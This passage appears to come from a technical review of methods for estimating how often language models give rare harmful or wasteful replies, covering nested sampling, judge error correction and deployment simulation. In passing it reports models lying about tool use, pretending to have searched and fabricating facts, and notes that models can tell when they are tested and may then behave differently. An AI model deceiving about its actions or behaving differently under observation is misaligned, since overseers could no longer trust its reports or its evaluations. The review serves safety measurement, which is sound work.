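Eshra and colleagues build each prompt from 200 independent Gaussian random numbers. A fixed random map turns the numbers into 40 points in the space where a helper model represents tokens, and the tokens nearest to each point form the prompt. A Markov chain can then change the numbers slightly, which may change only some of the tokens. Because the numbers follow a known distribution, the sampler needs only the replies of the model under test, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a commercial interface, along with ten open models.

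The RARETRAP method scores a reply by its length in tokens or by how much it repeats itself. It estimates the probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens and of a reply with a repetition score of at least 0.99. Both kinds of reply waste computing power, but a reply can meet either threshold without saying anything dangerous.

RARETRAP uses subset simulation, keeping a fixed one tenth of the prompts at each level. It draws 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the highest-scoring replies, and starts a chain from each. Together, the chains produce 900 new prompts above that level. Each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that meets the event's definition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The resulting estimate of 0.1³ ×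 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ required 3,700 replies.

The program by Eshra and colleagues first draws 200 prompts. If at least 20 are hits, it reports the share of hits and stops, so the estimates they advertise from as few as 200 evaluations are simple sampling. The program stopped at this stage in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, all for events with an estimated probability of at least 10%.

The levels help when the event is rarer. For the Sonnet estimate, simple sampling with 3,700 replies would give about one hit on average, with a relative error near 90%. With the levels, the usual splitting formula gives an error of 17% if all the samples are independent, and about 46% if each chain produces only near-copies of its first prompt. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 0.013 from 1,900 replies. Simple sampling with the same number of replies would have an error of 20%, compared with 13% and 27% for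 the levels under the same two assumptions, so the levels may not have improved the estimate.

Parulekar and Liu work with activations rather than prompts. These are the 512 numbers that a small model computes just before it scores every possible next token. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target token when the score is above zero. Computing the score requires only the last step of the model, and the score changes smoothly with the activations.

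Nobody knows the exact distribution of these activations, so Parulekar and Liu fit one to the activations from ordinary prompts and sample from the fit. Their chains take random steps with a drift toward more typical activations, and reject any step that falls below the current level. The choice of fit mattered more than the drift. In tuning, a Gaussian fit typically gave a loss five times as high as a fit with heavier tails, while removing the drift roughly doubled the loss.

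The result is a probability under the fitted distribution. Some of the extreme activations the chains reach may not correspond to any prompt, and if the fitted distribution has the wrong tails, the estimate is wrong even with perfect sampling.

GA-AMLS was tested on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, using 256 random target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At all three model sizes, it had lower squared error in log probability than the Wu and Hilton extrapolation method that recombines parts of activations. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate, so it did better on losses that penalize underestimates more heavily. Importance sampling over prompts often found no hits for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero.

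GA-AMLS estimates varied much less between repeated runs on the same token than their errors varied across tokens. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution, not to chains that were too short. More runs or longer chains would not remove such errors, and comparing repeated runs would not reveal them.

### What a tie does to a fixed-share level

A method that keeps the top tenth of samples at every level assumes that exactly a tenth of the probability lies above the new threshold. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 samples score above 300, another 80 score exactly 300, and the rest score lower. The hundredth-highest score is 300, which becomes the threshold. If the method keeps every sample that scores at least 300, it keeps 14% of them but records 10%, so the estimate is 29% too low. If it keeps only the samples that score above 300, it keeps 6% but still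 records 10%, so the estimate is 67% too high.

Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their level probabilities and that RARETRAP doesn't correct for them. They say ties arise when different sets of random numbers decode to the same prompt, which always gets the same reply under greedy decoding, or when different prompts get replies of the same length. The second cause is probably minor for long replies. If 0.2% of replies have exactly the threshold length, the recorded level probability of 10% is wrong by at most a fiftieth of its value.

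Capping reply length also causes few problems here. Eshra and colleagues cut replies off at 20,003 tokens, three above the 20,000-token threshold, so every endless reply scores 20,003 and counts as part of the event.

A plateau at the lowest score can also cause no error if it is small enough. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if every blocked prompt got the same lowest score, the other 27% would be above that plateau, so a threshold at the top tenth would also be above it and the plateau would cause no error.

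A plateau causes trouble when less than a tenth of the probability lies above it. The threshold then lands on the plateau, and the next samples, drawn from everything at or above that threshold, give the same threshold again. This seems to have happened in one of Eshra and colleagues' sensitivity tests, on Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200. The length thresholds were 275, 275, 312, 569 and 626 tokens before the run reached the event. The repetition threshold twice failed to rise.

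Each time the threshold repeats, the estimate falls by a factor of ten when it should stay the same. The probability of scoring at least 275, given a score of at least 275, is 1, but the method records 0.1. After five completed levels, the length estimate would be 10⁻⁵ or less. Eshra and colleagues report no estimate for either run. With 200 numbers per prompt, the length estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻³, but this setting also changes the distribution of prompts, so the two probabilities may differ.

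The invented judge from the discussion of plateaus, which gives 99% of outputs a score of 0, would stall such a method at the first level. The table shows what happens under four versions of the rule when the true probability of harm is 0.001:

| Samples kept | Factor recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | Always 0.1 | Never leaves score 0, and the estimate falls tenfold at every level |
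| Strictly above the threshold | Always 0.1 | 0.01, ten times too high |
| At or above the threshold | Share of samples kept | Never leaves score 0, and the estimate stays at 1 |
| Strictly above the threshold | Share of samples kept | 0.001, correct apart from random error |

RARETRAP follows the first rule. Parulekar and Liu count the samples at or above each threshold, as in the third row. Their score is continuous, so ties should arise only when a copied activation hasn't moved yet, and the count includes those ties. With a coarse judge, the same rule would leave the run stuck. The fourth rule is essentially the correction used by Walter and by Bréhier and colleagues, and it has the same large random error after a wide plateau.

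### A learned score and a one-sided bound

Wang and colleagues also keep a fixed share at each level, but they score a new case by the position of its hidden states in the guard model Llama Guard 3 relative to those of labelled harmful and harmless examples. They tried several ways of measuring this position. The one that worked best for misread handwritten digits did worse on jailbreaks, where a score based on principal components (the directions in which the hidden states vary most) worked best.

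Without reference values, it is hard to know which score to use. Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how well a score separates harmless from harmful examples, with a penalty for harmless examples that score like harmful ones. Its ranking of the candidate scores closely matched their ranking by actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the comparison covered only six families of scores, and Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

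They also prove a bound that holds at every level, even if the user decides when to stop after looking at the results. Let P be the true probability of reaching a level and P̂ the estimate. If no level's factor is too high on average, the ratio P̂/P has an average of at most 1. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. With 95% confidence, therefore,

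P > P̂/20.

For an estimate of 10⁻⁴, this puts the true probability above 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The bound protects against estimates that are too high, but a claim that a model is safe needs an upper limit on p, which the bound does not provide. A program that always returned zero would satisfy both the assumption and the bound. Ties make this problem more serious, because keeping every sample at or above a tied score while recording the fraction kept as 0.1 lowers the estimate, and the bound does not protect against estimates that are too low.

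### Splitting partial outputs

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, a method that comes from simulations of proteins. It starts N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and the model extends each by a few tokens. The method then sorts these partial outputs into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies, choosing which outputs to copy in proportion to their weights. The copies in a group share its total weight equally. After the last token, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful outputs.

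Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look like refusals and two look promising. After copying, each group has 50 members, so each promising answer has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each refusal a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If a tenth of the promising answers turn out harmful and none of the refusals do, the five harmful answers give an estimate of 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Copying puts half the samples in a group that holds 2% of the probability, and the estimate stays the same on average.

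The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. Let ψ be the ideal score discussed earlier, the probability that a partial output will end in the event. Writing more tokens doesn't change the average of ψ, and copying in proportion to weight doesn't change any group's expected contribution to the weighted sum of ψ. The expected weighted sum therefore stays at its starting value, p. After the last token, the weighted sum is the estimate, so the estimate's average is p.

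It therefore also works when the guiding score is flat. If every partial output gets the same score, they all fall into one group with a total weight of 1, and every copy again has a weight of 1/N. The estimate is then the share of outputs that are harmful, as in simple sampling. But the copying still picks at random, with replacement, so about 37% of the partial outputs disappear at each round and duplicates of others take their place. For large N, Liu and colleagues' variance formula reduces in this case to

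N × variance = p(1 − p) + the sum of Var(ψ) over all rounds of copying.

The first term is the variance of simple sampling. The second can't be negative, so a flat score never improves the estimate and usually makes it worse. The variance increases most when the first few tokens settle the outcome, because every later round then duplicates or discards outputs whose outcome is already settled. Var(ψ) is at most p(1 − p), so ten rounds could make the variance up to 11 times that of simple sampling. The increase is close to zero if the outcome isn't settled until the last few tokens. A program could avoid the increase by skipping the copying whenever there is only one group.

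Sorting outputs into equally likely random groups gives the same formula as a flat score, so the random-group test described earlier shows how a flat score would perform. On that story prompt, where p is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, 91% of the random-group runs returned zero. Simple sampling with the same 14,336 outputs would return zero about 84% of the time.

Ties in the guiding score also cause no bias, because tied outputs can go into the same group and the group keeps its actual weight, whether that is 10% or 99%. If the final harm score has only five values, the method adds up the weights of the outputs at or above the threshold.

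Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, described in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), also copies and discards partial outputs, but it learns twist functions to guide them toward a target that depends only on the finished text. Yang and colleagues point out that when the target is a yes/no event, training the twist functions requires examples of that event.

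Four of the five researchers behind the weighted-ensemble paper (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng) had published a multilevel version a few months earlier, in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). In the later paper, Liu and colleagues group the multilevel method with those that learn a proposal model and correct for it by importance sampling. They compare weighted ensemble sampling with the 2024 method but not with the multilevel one.

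### How large the measured gains are

Liu and colleagues report that, on the story prompt, the average estimates from their best versions came within 1% to 5% of the reference value. The reference value is too imprecise for such a fine comparison. It comes from 1,048,576 simple samples containing about 13 hits, so its relative error is about 28%. The averages are uncertain by a similar amount or more.

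The spread between runs is more informative. With 14,336 outputs, simple sampling has a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ on this prompt. The best weighted-ensemble version had 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is why it saves about half the outputs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (4.3 × 10⁻⁵) and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues (3.7 × 10⁻⁵) both did worse than simple sampling. These figures come from only a few dozen runs, whose estimates were very uneven, and could change considerably with more runs. Even for the best version, the standard deviation of a single run was 1.6 times the probability it was estimating.

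Liu and colleagues also tried harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 outputs per run and five runs per request. The last column, calculated from the reference probability, gives the standard deviation that simple sampling would have with 1,024 outputs:

| Request category | Reference from 10,000 outputs | Weighted ensemble, average | Weighted ensemble, spread | Simple sampling, spread |
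|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the method did not improve the estimates for the two more common events. It may have helped on the rarest, though five runs are too few to be sure. On the request for the rarest event, all five runs of twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero.

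Weighted ensemble sampling had a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changed after the run. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and rescored the outputs they already had. The change raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble versions that used hidden states were off by less than 2.5%. The two importance-sampling methods had concentrated on the original event, and their estimates were about 60% too low. The reference at the lower threshold is based on about 300 hits, so a 60% error is far larger than the reference's uncertainty.

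### What the reference values can confirm

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against simple sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. In all four, the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval from simple sampling, as did most estimates from individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

Wang and colleagues report that their estimates differed by an average of 2.6% from their jailbreak reference values, which had an average uncertainty of ±27.9%. If the ± ranges are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from an independent reference by about 11%. Such close agreement therefore suggests that the estimates and references share some data, and doesn't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. In their test on handwritten digits, where simple sampling could give good reference values, their method's average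 error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation, which consistently overestimated.

| Study | Event | Lowest probability checked | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | One token after a random prompt | 10⁻⁹ | About four hits behind the rarest references |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | A toxic story from a small model | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About 13 hits behind the reference |
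| Liu and colleagues, requests | A harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 × 10⁻³ in the table above | Five runs per request |
| Wang and colleagues | A successful jailbreak | About 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Small only because few users are assumed to attack |
| Eshra and colleagues | An over-long or repetitive reply | Within reach of simple sampling | Only four settings |

GA-AMLS reached the lowest probabilities, but its estimates for individual tokens had large errors. Across the methods and settings that Parulekar and Liu compared, the spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, and it was wider for GA-AMLS than for the extrapolation method. A spread of one power of ten means that tenfold errors are common. The noise in the reference values is at most about 0.2 on the same scale, so it can't explain the spread.

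None of these studies used a harm judge's grades to define successive levels. The three that use levels chose scores that take finely spaced values among ordinary cases: reply lengths and repetition, differences between logits, and positions in a guard model's hidden states. Weighted ensemble sampling used StrongREJECT scores to sort partial answers, but that method has no level probabilities that ties could distort. The plateau corrections of Fowlie and colleagues and of Walter therefore remain untested on a language model, as does the rank test for faulty replacements.

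None of these studies has compared a level-by-level estimate with a direct count of harmful answers from a safety-trained model when p is below 10⁻⁴. For a request with p = 10⁻⁵, a direct count accurate to 10% would require about ten million outputs, a thousand times as many as Liu and colleagues drew for each request.

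## What the estimate says about a deployed model

The methods described so far estimate p for a single prompt or for a chosen collection of prompts. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how many harmful replies it will give per day. Estimating that number also requires knowing what people ask and how often the judge is wrong, and mistakes about either can cause much larger errors than the sampling does.

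### An average over prompts

In use, the rate of harm is the average of p over all the requests people send:

R = Σ (share of requests with prompt c) × p(c), summing over all prompts c.

A few risky prompts can dominate this average. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | p | Harmful replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
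| Ordinary | nearly all | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Harmful, typical wording | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Harmful, unlucky wording | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 1 |

The ten requests a day with an unlucky wording cause 99% of the harm. A developer who tests 300 harmful requests drawn at random from this traffic has about a 74% chance of getting none of them. The average p in the test is then 10⁻⁶, about 100 times below the true average for harmful requests. If the test includes at least one, the average is at least three times too high. Using more live points would not reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of prompts.

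Real models can be this sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt to get around safety training, and estimated p for each version by importance sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 0.28 when it was for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

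That comparison exaggerates the typical effect, because it uses the highest of 25 estimates, and importance sampling can badly underestimate the original. Direct sampling confirms that wording matters, however. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to its riskiest paraphrase. The figures are the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

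| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

An estimate for one wording therefore says little about other ways of asking for the same thing. Estimates for many wordings are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose p is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

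For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has p above 0.1, there is a 9.5% chance that 100 new prompts include one, and a 99% chance that 5,000 do. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and found that it predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The method also can't predict a p higher than any in the test set, because F is 1 above that range and the formula gives a chance of zero.

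### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates beyond the test set. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has p = 10⁻⁴. Between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a p of about 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.017.

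The method assumes that for the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given p is a linear function of −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, supports this assumption for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts, so the forecast can change a lot with the choice of test set. In the example, if the riskiest test prompt had a p of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the two points would forecast about 0.003 instead of 0.017.

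The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models and 100,000 generated prompts per substance. Forecasts of the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, made from 100 to 1,000 others, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least about 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

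Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model would give at least one harmful reply when answering up to 500,000 prompts once each. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific sentence containing the instructions. This can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those with a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but with so few answers per prompt, they could not measure a p much below 1 in 500.

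Nested or importance sampling could estimate smaller values of p, but the ten highest of 1,000 noisy estimates tend to be too high. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may find new uses for it.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get a realistic mix of prompts from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This is simple sampling of R, with one reply per prompt.

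They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate in the previous model | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
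| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The predicted rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low, mainly because the test software differed from the real service. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

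Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell could behave differently. A GPT-5.2 classifier labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

All the rates in the table are above 10⁻⁶, and rarer events quickly become hard to detect. Williams and colleagues say that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million (the chance is about 10%). When they searched 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming their search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times.

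They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest already does this with posts to estimate what share of views goes to those that break the rules. Pinterest samples posts in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score, then weights the results to correct the bias. Adding a small constant to the score gives low-scoring posts some chance of selection.

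A developer could choose prompts for nested sampling in the same way. But a risk score that missed an unlucky wording would cause the same errors as an importance-sampling proposal that misses part of the event.

An estimate can be useful for comparing models even if the mix of prompts is unrealistic. Eshra and colleagues build RARETRAP's prompts from random numbers and describe the resulting probabilities as reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

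### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the harm

Even with the right prompts, a run estimates how often the judge flags an output, and when harm is rare, most flagged outputs can be false positives, as in the earlier example of a judge that makes lucky mistakes. To see how far a correction can help, let d be the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and a its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Then

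measured rate = p × d + (1 − p) × a.

With p = 10⁻⁷, d = 0.9 and a = 10⁻⁴, the measured rate is 1.0009 × 10⁻⁴, and about one flagged output in 1,100 is harmful. A model 100 times safer would have a measured rate only 0.09% lower, so it would be very hard to tell the two models apart by their measured rates. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues, who use the same equation, tune their judge mainly to reduce false positives.

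Published false-positive rates can be much higher than 10⁻⁴. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe replies to jailbreaks and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, people checked 500 judged replies and found that the judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger.

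These rates come from samples with many difficult cases and don't apply to every model. For 82% of requests, the StrongREJECT judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers to each, so the judge's false-positive rate on each of those requests was probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. A model that explains its refusals at length may trigger more false positives than one that refuses in a sentence. The rate therefore has to be measured on the model and prompts being studied.

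If d and a are known, rearranging the equation gives p:

p = (measured rate − a) / (d − a).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. It estimates d and a from outputs that people have labelled, and its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both estimates.

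The correction works poorly for rare harm because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, people would have to label about 10 billion harmless outputs to estimate a to within 10⁻⁷, and the error would still be about as large as p.

Using the same d and a for several models can also mislead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions this way, and the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model.

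### Human review of flagged outputs

The human review described earlier avoids the subtraction. Multiplying the measured rate by h, the share of flagged outputs that reviewers confirm as harmful, gives an estimate of p × d. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged outputs in the example and find none harmful. By the rule of three, h is probably below 0.3%. Since the measured rate is 10⁻⁴, p × d is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating p × d to within 10% would require about 100 confirmed cases, and reviewers would have to read about 111,000 flagged outputs to find them.

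Simple sampling would need ten million outputs to collect 1,000 flagged ones. Nested sampling would provide 1,000 final live points with far fewer outputs, though those points would need to be reasonably independent.

Reviewing flagged outputs can't find harm that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge evaluating transaction-handling AI agents detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If d were 0.2 for individual outputs, the true p would be five times the reviewed estimate. According to the paper, when a judge flags nothing, independent human labels are needed to put an upper bound on the true rate, because the judge may be unable to recognise the failure.

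Reading random unflagged outputs doesn't solve this, because finding no harm in 3,000 of them only shows that the rate of missed harm is probably below 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times the p in the example. Reviewers could concentrate on outputs that score just below the threshold, but they would still miss harmful replies that the judge scores as low as refusals. These are likely to include replies in code or an unusual format, which were especially hard to judge in the MLCommons benchmark, even for trained people.

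Another option is to estimate d on harmful outputs from jailbreaks or a less safe model. This works only if the judge recognises the target model's own rare harmful outputs about as well as it recognises those.

### From ln p to incidents per day

Suppose the estimate of p, corrected for judge errors, is 10⁻⁷, and the model receives 20 million requests a day of the kind tested. The expected number of harmful replies is then two a day. If the standard error of ln p is s, an approximate 95% range comes from dividing and multiplying by e^(2s):

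| Error in ln p (s) | Expected harmful replies per day |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 15 |
| 2.3 | 0.02 to 200 |

The first row is roughly the sampling error of an ideal run with 1,000 live points. The last row corresponds to a tenfold error.

Errors from independent sources combine by adding their squares on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the run contributes 0.12, human review 0.2 (20 harmful outputs out of 100 read), and the choice of prompts 1.0. The total is

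√(0.12² + 0.2² + 1.0²) = 1.03,

so the range is about 0.26 to 16 a day. Running the sampler for longer would barely narrow it. Quoting only the range from the run would make the result seem about six times more precise at each end than it is.

These ranges are for the expected number, and actual counts also vary by chance. If the expected number is exactly two a day, about 14% of days will have no harmful replies and about 5% will have five or more.

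A report is most useful when it gives p, the judge's error rates and the assumed traffic separately. If traffic turns out to be twice as high as assumed, anyone can double the expected number of incidents without repeating the run. The report should also include the exact prompts, the decoding settings and the threshold for harm, since p depends on all three. To judge the sampling, readers need the number of live points, the number of moves per replacement and the results of separate runs.

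### When a run never reaches the event

The upper bound from a run that stops before reaching the event can be false if the moves never get from refusals to complying answers. This is true even when the bound looks very strong, like the 10⁻¹⁰ in the earlier example with 1,000 live points and 23,000 removals.

A reader who doesn't trust the sampler's moves can rely only on the outputs that the model wrote from scratch. The 1,000 initial live points give an upper bound of 0.003 by the rule of three. With 20 moves per replacement and 200-token outputs, the run also makes about 2,300 moves that cut before the first token. These moves also produce independent draws, which lowers the bound to about 0.0009. The rest of the apparent improvement, from 0.0009 to 10⁻¹⁰, depends entirely on the sampler.

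Neither repeated runs nor the rank test would reliably reveal a region the sampler missed, and Wang and colleagues prove only a lower bound. A better test is to run the same sampler, with the same settings, on requests for which simple sampling has already found harmful answers at a known rate. If the sampler misses those answers, its upper bounds on other requests should not be trusted. Finding them would be some evidence for the bounds, though a rarer kind of harm may be harder to reach.

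### What outsiders can measure

Outside researchers usually have neither a company's conversations nor full access to its model. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could replace private ones, using WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across models, the rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which one would misbehave less. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, because its conversations all come from ChatGPT.

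Some misbehaviour, such as deception, is easier to recognise from the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for such behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Limited access also rules out some of the estimators compared earlier. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still use simple sampling, or search over prompts as RARETRAP does.

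### Agents that act on an environment

An AI agent can run code, change files or send messages, then choose its next action based on the results. Its output is therefore a sequence of actions and results, so p depends on the environment as well as the model. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user's replies. The importance weight still includes only the models' probabilities, because the simulated user responds to a given conversation the same way with either model, so the probabilities of its replies cancel.

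Nested sampling could use a similar regeneration move, cutting a sequence at a random step and letting the agent continue from there. But the program would first have to restore every file, database and account to its state at that step. This is feasible in an isolated copy of the environment. In a live system, the program can't undo a sent email or a payment, and the test itself could cause real harm.

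Developers therefore simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then tested whether another model could tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra information, the figure was only 11.6%.

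A simulator can be realistic in most sessions and still get rare events wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records only when a backup has failed and a server times out halfway through an update. If the simulator never produces that combination, the estimate will be zero no matter how many live points the run uses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this limitation in tests of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. The tests use invented responses for tools that change data, so they can't show how the bank's real systems would behave or what side effects an action would have.
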